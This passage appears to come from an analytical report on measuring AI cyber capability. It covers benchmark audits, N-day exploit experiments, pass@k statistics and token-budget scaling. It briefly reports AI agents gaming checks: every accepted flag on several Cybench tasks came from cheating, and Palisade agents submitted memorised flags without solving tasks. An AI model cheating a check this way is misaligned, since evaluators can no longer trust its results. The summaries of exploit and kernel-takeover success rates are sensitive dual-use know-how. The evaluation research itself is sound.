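The security company depthfirst considers CyberGym Level 1 saturated. It writes in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several companies now claim scores above 90 percent, and that the difference between 90 and 95 percent may come more from tuning for the benchmark than from skill. It also found that some of the remaining failures came from flaws in the tasks, such as a description that did not match the patch.

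### The audit of CyberGym

Ding and Wu examined this problem across the whole benchmark in November 2026. They first asked whether all the materials for a task concerned the same flaw, and then whether the inputs that passed had triggered that flaw. For both questions, the target was the flaw that caused the crash in the task's crash report.

They labelled the materials of 338 tasks, or 22.4 percent, as inconsistent. In 178 of these, the patched version still seems to contain part of the flaw, so a correct input can crash both versions and so fail the task. In one task, for example, developers had added a missing check to one branch of the code but not to a similar branch beside it. GLM-5.3 crashed the vulnerable version in the right place, but its input also crashed the patched version, apparently through the other branch, so it failed. Wang, Shi and colleagues had found and corrected 18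 incomplete patches when they built the benchmark, but many more seem to have remained.

In another 110 tasks, both the description and the patch concern a different flaw from the one in the crash report. An agent that follows the description may look for the wrong flaw. The remaining 50 tasks have smaller problems, such as a description so broad that it also fits another flaw.

A language model labelled every task twice. Its two labels agreed on 1,400 tasks, and human experts settled the other 107. Reviewers who could not see the labels then checked 90 of the 1,400 and found two errors, both tasks wrongly labelled as inconsistent. The true number of inconsistent tasks may therefore be slightly lower than 338, although such a small sample could also have missed inconsistent tasks that were labelled as consistent.

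Ding and Wu checked whether the 1,286 inputs that passed the two-build check in a full run of GLM-5.3 had triggered the same flaw as the original crash. They counted an input as a match if the sanitizer reported the same type of error, with the same three function calls nearest to it. For most of the others, a language model compared the input with the source code to find the cause of the crash. It classified 89 of the passing inputs as triggering a different flaw. Another 10 could not be classified because they crashed the program without a usable sanitizer report.

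One of the 89 came from a task on HarfBuzz, a software library that arranges text on the screen. The target was a flaw in how HarfBuzz reads one kind of table in a font file. GLM-5.3's font had no such table and crashed a different part of the library. It passed because the patched version happened to fix that part too.

| Task materials | Tasks | Passing inputs | Passes on a different flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
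| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 1,052 | 39 (3.7%) |
| Flaw matching the description remains in the patched version | 205 | 147 | 19 (12.9%) |
| Description and patch concern another flaw | 110 | 70 | 28 (40.0%) |
| Misleading description only | 14 | 9 | 3 (33.3%) |
| Wrong patch only | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 1,286 | 89 (6.9%) |

GLM-5.3's score falls from 85.3 to 78.8 percent if a pass also requires confirmation that the input triggers the target vulnerability. About 92 percent of its accepted inputs were correct by this standard, compared with about 84 percent of the accepted flags in Milner and colleagues' study. Correcting the task materials would not remove all the errors, since 39 of the 89 errors came from tasks with no known inconsistency.

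The check can also reject inputs that trigger the target flaw. Of the 149 inputs that crashed both the vulnerable and patched versions, 20 had triggered that flaw in the vulnerable version. Rejected inputs can even reveal new vulnerabilities. In the 2025 tests, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed patched versions. Thirty-five of them still crashed the latest versions, and Wang, Shi and colleagues traced these crashes to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

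Ding and Wu caution that nobody has independently validated their verdicts on the inputs. Two different flaws can produce matching crash reports, and a language model can misjudge the cause of a crash. They also studied only one run of one model, so other models may hit the wrong flaw more or less often. MDASH's score of 95.95 percent, among the best, leaves about 61 failures. If Microsoft used the full benchmark, the system passed at least 277 of the 338 inconsistent tasks, and some of those passes may be for the wrong flaw.

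### From patches to crashes

Attackers can study a newly published repair to learn what was wrong, then attack systems that have not installed it yet. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (June 2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested how well Anthropic's models can identify the flaw from the repair. They took 18 security repairs to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the counterpart of Chrome's V8. For each one, the model received the code change and two copies of the engine, from before and after the repair, both with AddressSanitizer switched on. The model could therefore run the complete two-build check itself, which an agent at CyberGym's Level 1 cannot do.

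Each model had three attempts per repair, each with a budget of 3 million tokens. Opus 4.5 produced a passing crash for 2 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview produced 13 of its crashes within 40 minutes, but the last took about three hours.

The team then gave the three best models 50 attempts at every flaw. Mythos Preview reproduced seven of the flaws in all 50 attempts, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. Extra attempts add nothing on a flaw that a model reproduces every time, so they could help the two weaker models on more of the flaws.

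Xiao and colleagues state that a pass confirms that the model hit the intended bug. The CyberGym audit gives some reason to doubt this, because the two copies came from different Firefox releases, which usually differ by many bug fixes. A crash from any other bug fixed in the same release would also pass. This was probably uncommon, though, because the model could see the relevant code change.

Turning the crashes into exploits was harder. The researchers gave the models crashing inputs from the first test and asked them for an exploit that could read a secret file on the vulnerable version but not on the patched one. Mythos Preview succeeded on eight flaws, Opus 4.8 on two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on one each.

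Full control also cost much more than a crash in a second test, which used 21 patches to the Windows kernel. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the patched flaws for about $2,200, or roughly $120 per crash. It gained full control through eight of them for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. In this test, a language model also reviewed the results to exclude crashes from unrelated flaws.

### Real bugs and serious bugs

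Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claim in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that sanitizers "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". As evidence, they cite 112 reports, all of real bugs, that Anthropic sent to Mozilla in early 2026 after Opus 4.6 had searched nearly 6,000 of Firefox's source files.

The CyberGym audit is consistent with this, because the 89 inputs that missed their targets all made a program misuse its memory. They revealed real defects, though not the ones the tasks specified. Someone searching for unknown flaws has no specific target and no patched version to compare with, and needs only the first half of the check to know that a bug exists.

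Not every real bug is a security problem. Of the 112 Firefox bugs, 22 were security vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity. Some of the other 90 were assertion failures, in which a program stops itself because an assumption its programmers made was false. Mozilla had still fixed more than 100 of the 112 bugs by early March, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

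Whether a vulnerability is exploitable is harder to determine, because a failed attempt may only mean that the attacker lacked skill. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Opus 4.6 write exploits for the Firefox bugs. Only two succeeded, in a test environment without some of the browser's usual defenses. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. Many of the bugs that Opus 4.6 failed to exploit may therefore have been exploitable.

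Anthropic also grades crashes on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. In one run on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest steps and ten at the highest. Counting crashes alone would not show this difference in severity.

### What a crash check misses

A sanitizer checks only the code that runs on a given input, so a program that does not crash may still contain memory errors elsewhere. Sanitizers also cannot detect flaws in which a program handles memory correctly but allows something it should not, such as a website that accepts a login without the password or lets an ordinary user delete another user's files. The program runs normally in these cases, so recognizing the flaw requires knowing what the program is supposed to allow.

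Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many such logic errors, including ways for outsiders to make themselves administrators. It also found mistakes in encryption software that let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. The researchers say they cannot validate these findings as reliably as memory errors.

CyberGym's tasks cover memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs. CyberGym leaves logic errors, weaknesses in cryptography, and web and mobile applications to future work. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that a model can find a faulty permission on a website.

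A machine can check for logic errors if someone first writes down what must not happen. CVE-Bench does this when it tests whether an agent has logged in as the administrator. For an unfamiliar program, somebody has to work out those rules first. Mythos Preview can often infer them from the code, for example that a login function should admit only authorised users. But the evidence for a flaw then rests partly on the model's own judgment, and a maintainer has to decide whether the model has understood the program correctly.

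## What many independent attempts show

When a flag or a crash can confirm success, a failed attempt on a private copy uses up only compute. The simplest way to use more inference compute is therefore to start over, with no memory of earlier failures, until an attempt passes the check. Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It usually rises quickly at first and then more slowly as k grows.

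### From one task to many

Suppose a model solves a certain task with chance *p* on each attempt, so it fails with chance 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. At least one succeeds in every other case, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Evaluators calculate this for each task in a set and then average the results. They cannot average *p* first, because tasks differ in difficulty and the formula behaves very differently for easy and hard ones. In an invented set of ten tasks, four are easy (*p* = 0.5), three are hard (*p* = 0.05), and three are very hard (*p* = 0.001).

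| Tasks | Chance per attempt | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four easy | 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Three hard | 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| Three very hard | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Average of all ten | | 22% | 52% | 73% | 89% |

Going from one attempt to ten adds about 30 percentage points to the average success rate. The next 90 attempts add about 20, and the 900 after that add about 16. If all ten tasks had the same 22 percent chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would already bring the average to 91 percent, and a hundred would solve practically all of them.

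### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows the true value of *p* for a real task, so evaluators run *n* attempts, count the successes *c*, and estimate pass@k from those two numbers. The standard formula is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible choices that contain no success. For example, if 3 of 12 attempts succeed, there are 792 ways to choose five of the twelve, and 126 of them contain only failures. The estimate for pass@5 is therefore 84 percent. Putting the observed rate of 25 percent into the simpler formula would give 76 percent, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

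The estimator cannot give a value for more attempts than the evaluator ran, and it gives zero for any task with no successes. An evaluator who ran 12 attempts at a very hard task from the example would see no successes about 99 percent of the time, and could not then tell the task from an impossible one.

### Why the gains slow down

After *k* independent attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the tasks where its chance of success on a single attempt is well above 1/*k*, and has probably not solved those where it is well below that. The share of tasks still unsolved is therefore roughly the share where this chance is below 1/*k*. How fast the unsolved share shrinks as *k* grows depends on how many very hard tasks the set contains.

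If the share of tasks with a chance of success per attempt below *x* is proportional to *x*ᵃ for small *x*, then the share still unsolved after *k* attempts follows a power law, proportional to 1/*k*ᵃ. With *a* = 0.3, halving the number of unsolved tasks takes ten times as many attempts. The failure rate on each task still falls exponentially, which is much faster.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a power law in the average requires this kind of spread near zero, and that such a spread always produces one. The paper also checks this on small language models solving 128 mathematics problems and on attempts to get chatbots to answer 159 harmful requests. In both, the failure rate on each item fell exponentially, while the average usually followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which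 answered every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. Its average improved faster than a power law because no very hard items remained to slow it down.

Results on the ten invented tasks would eventually resemble those of Llama 3 8B. After a few thousand attempts, only the three hardest tasks are likely to be still unsolved, and 10,000 attempts would almost certainly solve those too. A real benchmark may contain tasks that a model can't solve in any number of attempts.

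A spread of difficulties also affects how best to divide a budget of attempts among tasks. A task with chance *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the invented tasks take 2, 20 or 1,000 attempts each. Solving all ten one after another would take about 3,070 attempts, with 98 percent spent on the three hardest. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) proved that trying every unsolved task once, then repeating, solves more tasks for a given number of attempts than finishing each task before starting the next, whatever the spread of difficulties. They confirmed the advantage on coding, mathematics and reasoning tasks, though not on cyber tasks.

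### When the check makes mistakes

A correct attempt helps a user only if it can be identified, so pass@k describes attainable performance only with a reliable verifier. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) measures the shortfall as pass@k minus the share of tasks on which the system selects a correct answer.

The ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found for imperfect verifiers is lowest on the hardest tasks. The verifier in the earlier example accepts every correct solution and 0.1 percent of failed attempts. About 91 percent of the solutions it accepts are right when a model succeeds on 1 percent of its attempts, but only about 9 percent are right when the model succeeds on 0.01 percent. Even a very small error rate can therefore make most accepted solutions wrong on tasks where success is rare, which is where repeated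 attempts are most useful.

The average score may hide this problem. With the same verifier and 100 attempts, the average score on the ten invented tasks would be 75 percent, but the first accepted solution would be correct on 72 percent of them. Almost all of this 3-point gap comes from the three hardest tasks, where half of the accepted solutions would be wrong.

A late success is also less likely to be correct than an early one. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a simple model of tasks that are either easy or hard. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and wrong solutions are more common on hard tasks. They set the model's parameters to match Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems, with a verifier that accepts a quarter of wrong programs. A solution accepted on the first attempt is then right about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 38 percent for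 one accepted on the fourth.

Cyber checks are usually much better than that, but not perfect. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that cybersecurity tasks inherently have perfect verifiers, so how much repeated attempts help depends mainly on how varied they are. This seems too strong, given the wrongly accepted flags and crashes described earlier. In a more extreme case, *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that on 5 of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, every accepted flag in the standard runs came from cheating. Pass@k would count those tasks as solved although no model had solved them.

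Errors in flag checks also depend on the task, rather than occurring at a fixed 0.1 percent rate. A thousand failed attempts at a well-built task would produce no false acceptances, but a few attempts may be enough to produce one if the task exposes its flag. Repairing faulty tasks therefore helps more than making the flag comparison stricter.

### Code and mathematics in 2024

The best-known measurements of repeated attempts are in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which preceded the Oxford thesis described earlier. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per problem on two sets of mathematics word problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of competitive programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model must fix reported bugs in real software, they stopped at 250 attempts to save money.

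DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open model, fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per bug and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent with a single attempt. Repetition could also save money. With the same agent software, five DeepSeek attempts per bug fixed 29.6 percent of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one GPT-4o attempt per bug fixed 24 percent for $39.

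Weak models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02 percent of the programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. But eight models from the Pythia family solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

On the mathematics word problems, the model often produced a correct answer that the researchers could not reliably identify without the answer key. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9 percent of the harder problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.4 percent within 10,000. To select answers without the key, the researchers tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the answers. The best result from these methods rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent over the same range. The programming and proof tasks had automatic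 checks, so producing more correct solutions directly improved the results.

The automatic checks were not perfect. About 11 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution. Of 122 programming problems with known correct solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one of them. The mathematics curve may also be somewhat too high, because the key covers only the final answer, which a model can reach by luck. The researchers read 105 solutions with correct answers to the easier problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90 percent, which suggests luck played a small part there. They did not read solutions from the weakest models, one of which rose from 0.27 to 57 percent on the harder problems with 10,000 attempts.

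Later work has narrowed the gap. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined many unreliable verifiers, giving more weight to those that seemed more accurate, and used them to choose among repeated answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The chosen answers were right 87.7 percent of the time on average across several reasoning and mathematics tests, about the same as o3-mini, a reasoning model. So repeated attempts can still help on a task without an automatic check, but choosing among them is harder and takes more compute.

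### Repeated attempts at capturing flags

The published cyber experiments are much smaller. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Palisade, used 85 tasks from InterCode-CTF, a high-school-level benchmark. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained open models on simulated records of people solving CTF tasks and tested them on three benchmarks, including the university-level NYU CTF Bench. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Cybench scores for ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks, and *CT0* (2026) gives them for three attempts at each of 33.

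| Source | Benchmark | Model | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtayev and colleagues | InterCode-CTF | GPT-4 | 47% | 62% (k = 10) |
| Turtayev and colleagues | InterCode-CTF | GPT-4o | 31% | 51% (k = 10) |
| Zhuo and colleagues | NYU CTF Bench | Qwen3 14B | 2.0% | 3.0% (k = 2) |
| Zhuo and colleagues | NYU CTF Bench | Qwen3 14B with CTF training | 7.7% | 9.6% (k = 2) |
| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | Cybench | Llama 4 Maverick | Not given | 17.5% (k = 10) |
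| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | Cybench | Qwen3-Coder | Not given | 25% (k = 10) |
| *CT0* | Cybench | GPT-5.5 | Not given | 82% (k = 3) |

More attempts help, but far less than they would if all the tasks in a benchmark were equally difficult. In that case, ten attempts would have taken GPT-4o to 97 percent on InterCode-CTF, rather than the 51 percent it reached. A second attempt would have taken the trained Qwen3 model from 7.7 to 14.8 percent, but it reached only 9.6 percent. The models seem to solve some tasks fairly reliably and to have almost no chance on many others, as in the invented example.

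Palisade gained more by improving the agent than by repeating attempts. The first and final versions both used GPT-4o as their main model. The first could take only ten actions per task and saw only part of its own history. It solved 43 of the 85 tasks with ten attempts at each. The final version had more tools, more actions and a complete history. It also reasoned before each action and used o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to plan. With five attempts, it solved 81 tasks (95 percent), and 78 without the planning step. A low pass@k may therefore reflect poor agent software as well as a weak model.

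Some of Palisade's successes may have come from memory. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. It needed only one or two turns for seven of these, from which the researchers infer that those tasks were simple. But their agents sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks, so the models had probably seen some of the benchmark during training.

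In the Cyber-Zero tests, the trained models outscored the untrained ones at every number of attempts from one to five, though their gains had begun to level off by the fifth. A model that always picks its most likely next token gives the same answer every time, so the researchers added randomness to vary the attempts, but this also made each attempt less likely to succeed. The trained Qwen3 14B scored 9.9 percent on NYU CTF Bench in one attempt without randomness, slightly more than its 9.6 percent from two attempts with it.

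Training that improves a model's first attempt can reduce the number of tasks it solves over many attempts. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, studied this in mathematics, where a common training method rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a training batch of eight attempts contains no success 92 percent of the time. The model can then lose the rare correct approach before training rewards it, and afterwards it solves fewer problems in 256 attempts than it did before training. Wei and colleagues saw signs of the same trade-off on CTF tasks. It is unclear how much this affects the strongest 2026 models, because nobody seems to have published results for them on a standard cyber benchmark with hundreds of attempts per task.

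### A fixed compute budget

Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with little compute and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from 2024, and limited the attacker to 8 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, costing less than $36. In the main test, they ran each of 36 InterCode-CTF tasks 12 times and used the standard estimator to calculate success rates for up to ten attempts.

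The agent succeeded in 58 percent of single attempts. The best strategy within the budget raised this rate by more than 40 percent in relative terms, to above 80 percent. Independent attempts achieved a significant part of what was possible, but attempts that used earlier failures did better for the same compute. Pass@k from independent attempts can therefore underestimate what a determined user could get from a model. More attempts also raised success on NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, with diminishing returns.

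The test was small enough that each task counted for almost 3 percentage points, and it was easy, since the tasks came from a competition for high-school students. The result shows that spending $36 can make a considerable difference when a model already solves more than half of the tasks, but not that it would have a similar effect on a task the model almost always fails.

None of these experiments made more than 12 attempts per task, while *Large Language Monkeys* made up to 10,000. The experiments therefore cover at most one order of magnitude of inference compute, far less than the six that Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible for tasks whose solutions are easy to check.

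### What one attempt achieves in 2026

On the older benchmarks, the best models now solve so many tasks in one attempt that repeated attempts can add little. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview score 100 percent on Cybench in single attempts, while Qwen3-Coder scores 25 percent with ten, although the agent software and the selection of tasks differed. *CT0* treats Cybench as saturated even for systems that solve 27 or 28 of 33 tasks in three attempts. It instead uses 171 guided steps from the same tasks, with one attempt and a small budget for each. The strongest model gets 56.1 percent of these steps right.

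Smaller open models have more room to improve. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 19.7 percent on NYU CTF Bench. Two models that other developers built from it scored 4.8 and 23.4 percent, so further training could raise the score or greatly reduce it.

The strongest models also have room to improve on harder tests. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on only about 17 percent of the flaws with one attempt at each. It might succeed on some of the rest once in ten or a hundred attempts, while others may be impossible to exploit. One attempt per flaw is too few to tell which are which.

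### One success or success every time

Pass@k can be high even when a system is unreliable. Another measure, sometimes written pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which for one task is *p*ᵏ. A model that succeeds on 90 percent of its attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten, but has only a 35 percent chance of succeeding all ten times. Averaged over the ten invented tasks, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 39 percent, and the chance that all three succeed is 5 percent.

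Pass@k is a suitable measure for an attacker who can experiment on a private copy of the target and needs only one working result. If a way into any of a hundred systems would do, the attacker can try each system once and then repeat, as Meir and colleagues recommend, to avoid spending the budget on the most difficult one.

Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, is the relevant measure for an attacker who gets only one try. Wei and colleagues give the example of a login page that locks an account after several failures, so earlier attempts affect later ones. Reliability matters even more when an attack has many linked steps. If ten steps each work 90 percent of the time and the attacker cannot repeat any of them, the whole attack succeeds about 35 percent of the time.

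A defender has to stop every attempt, and the chance of doing so is 1 minus the attacker's pass@k. A defense that stops 99 percent of independent attempts has a 37 percent chance of stopping a hundred in a row. This is probably too pessimistic for real defenses, because attempts that rely on the same flaw are not independent and repairing the flaw stops them all. Defenders can also benefit from many attempts when they search their own software for flaws before an attacker does. Extra compute may help less with investigating attacks that have already happened. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that the strongest models came close to their best results on such tasks within about 20 tool calls, while their success on Cybench kept rising with spending.

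Pass@1 measures what an ordinary user can expect, pass^k measures whether a model is dependable, and pass@k is closest to what a patient attacker could achieve. Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely. In the Firefox tests described earlier, the number of flaws Mythos Preview reproduced at least once in three attempts was twice the number it reproduced in every one of 50 attempts.

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt fails ten times in a row 35 percent of the time, and an attacker who made 100 attempts with the same model would almost certainly succeed at least once. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep increasing the number of attempts until the score stops rising, and that they publish evidence that it has stopped. This can take a lot of time and compute when one attempt lasts hours.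 Schaeffer and colleagues offer a method that needs fewer attempts. It estimates the spread of task difficulties from a moderate number of attempts, then uses that estimate to predict the rest of the curve. On artificial data, its relative error in predicting how fast the curve rises was about a tenth of the usual method's. The method still depends on an assumption about how many very hard tasks there are, and on a cyber benchmark some of the tasks with no successes may be broken.

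## What longer single attempts show

With serial scaling, the extra compute goes into one longer attempt instead of many separate ones, so the agent can build on what it has already found.

### How an attempt keeps going

In each attempt, as in the Cybench login task, a program called a scaffold sends the model's commands to a test machine and returns the outputs, repeating this until the agent succeeds, gives up or runs out of budget.

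A language model keeps no memory between replies, so the scaffold has to resend the history of the attempt each turn. The total token count therefore grows much faster than the history. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 130,000 tokens long after 65 turns, but the model has processed about 4.3 million tokens in total. So an attempt that uses 50 million tokens contains far fewer than 50 million tokens of new work.

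The history also becomes too long for the model to read at once. In the scaffold McFadyen and colleagues describe, the model summarizes its earlier turns once the history passes 130,000 tokens, and the summary replaces those turns. The attempt can then continue for tens of millions of tokens, but a summary may omit something the agent needs later, such as a password or a list of approaches that have already failed.

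The agent gets most of its feedback in this loop long before the final check, such as when a server returns an error message, a stolen password opens an account, or a program crashes in an informative way. In McFadyen and colleagues' cyber runs, the oracle feedback covered only the whole task, so the agent had to infer partial progress from how the target behaved.

This intermediate feedback can make a long attempt far more efficient than many short ones. Suppose an attack has ten consecutive steps, and each try at a step works half the time. An agent that has to start again after any failure succeeds only if all ten steps work the first time, which happens about once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that can retry just the failed step needs about 20 tries in total. It has this advantage only if it can tell whether a step worked and a failed try doesn't spoil the target. Retrying also doesn't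 help with a step that the agent cannot do at all.

### Budgets of 50 million tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested how much models gain from longer attempts. They published the results in March 2026 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They concluded that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

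On AISI's tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, if the trend continued that far.

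The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's full suite has 70 to 80 such tasks, so this is about six tasks at most. Still, they were among the harder ones, and an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded that no model could do them.

A single long attempt was fairly cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. A full evaluation costs much more because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model.

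Older models also improved with larger budgets, but by less, and the extra budget mostly went to attempts that still failed. According to AISI, many earlier models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches.

AISI and Irregular give three limitations. They tested only cyber tasks, so results in other fields may differ. They could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold. They made enough attempts to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves and the points where they flatten could shift with more data.

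Evaluators usually produce these curves by running long attempts, then scoring each one as if it had stopped at various earlier points. If an agent succeeds after 12 million tokens, the attempt counts as a failure at 10 million and a success at 20 million. This saves money because one attempt gives results for every smaller budget. But an agent that knew it had only 10 million tokens might have worked differently, so the curve could understate what an agent can do when it knows its budget is small.

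### When to stop an attempt

A longer attempt raises the chance of success, but it also makes each failure more expensive. Irregular proposed a measure that takes both into account:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successful attempts

In an invented example, an evaluator makes 100 attempts at a hard task, and tokens cost $1 per million. One attempt succeeds after 2 million tokens. Another 19 succeed between 2 and 10 million, averaging 6 million, and 10 more succeed between 10 and 50 million, averaging 30 million. The other 70 never succeed. Each attempt stops when it succeeds or reaches the budget.

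| Budget per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| 10 million tokens | 20 | $916 | $46 |
| 50 million tokens | 30 | $3,916 | $131 |

With the smallest budget, almost every attempt ends before the agent can finish, so the evaluator pays for 99 failures to get one success. Raising the budget to 10 million tokens adds 19 successes for $716, or about $38 each, which lowers the average cost per success. Raising it to 50 million adds ten more for $3,000, or $300 each. The average then rises, because most of the extra money goes to attempts in which the agent has taken a wrong approach or reached a problem the model cannot solve.

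AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise on their difficult tasks. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the low point to estimate capability without overspending. That seems right for estimating the cost of a success, but less so for finding out what a model can do. In the example, a budget set at the low point misses a third of the successes. On AISI's own tasks, such a budget could exclude the 8 percent that models solved only after 10 million tokens.

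An attacker who can choose among many similar targets might give up on each one at the low point and move on to the next. An attacker who needs to get into one particular system has to keep paying, but a late success may still cost little compared with what the system is worth.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* offered an explanation for the steady rise with larger budgets. The researchers took 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of task AI models can complete. For each task, they compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The relationship followed a power law:

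tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens, so larger budgets bring longer tasks within reach. If a suite's token requirements are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, each doubling of the budget adds about the same share of tasks, and success rises with the logarithm of the budget. The spread of difficulties shapes pass@k curves in a similar way.

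The power law is only a rough guide. It leaves out tasks that no agent solved, and some of those may need more tokens than anyone has tried. AISI also reports a lot of variation around the trend and has not yet published the underlying work. AISI's illustration doesn't fit the exponent well. It gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for week-long work. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 would mean about 230 to 2,400 times as many tokens, whereas the illustration has about a million times as many.

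Some long tasks also take relatively few tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the suite on every attempt with no more than 2.5 million tokens. These tasks take an expert eight hours or more, but much of that time may go to reading or routine work that a model does quickly.

### How the budget changes the time horizon

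A time horizon depends on the budget because a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It used these times to estimate each model's horizon at an 80 percent success rate.

AISI found that this 80 percent horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best current models when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. In both cases, a 20-fold increase in budget lengthened the horizon six- or sevenfold.

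If a lack of tokens were the only obstacle, the power law would predict a larger gain. With 20 times the tokens, models should complete tasks 20 times as long if the exponent is 1.0, and about 70 times as long if it is 0.7. The smaller gain suggests that models also fail on long tasks for other reasons, such as a step they cannot do. The comparison is crude because the power law uses the successful attempt with the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires success four times out of five.

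The token budget also affects how fast the field appears to improve. Among models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit understates their ability more than that of older models.

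The direction of these results is better supported than the exact numbers. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task AISI tested. AISI had previously written that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate a horizon. A frontier horizon of two hours at 2.5 million tokens is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six longest tasks at that limit. Failures on shorter tasks may have lowered the estimate, or the two-hour figure may describe a trend across models that Mythos Preview exceeds. AISI needs more tasks longer than eight hours to settle this.

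### The Last Ones

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time. To test long attacks, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network with four sections and about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours.

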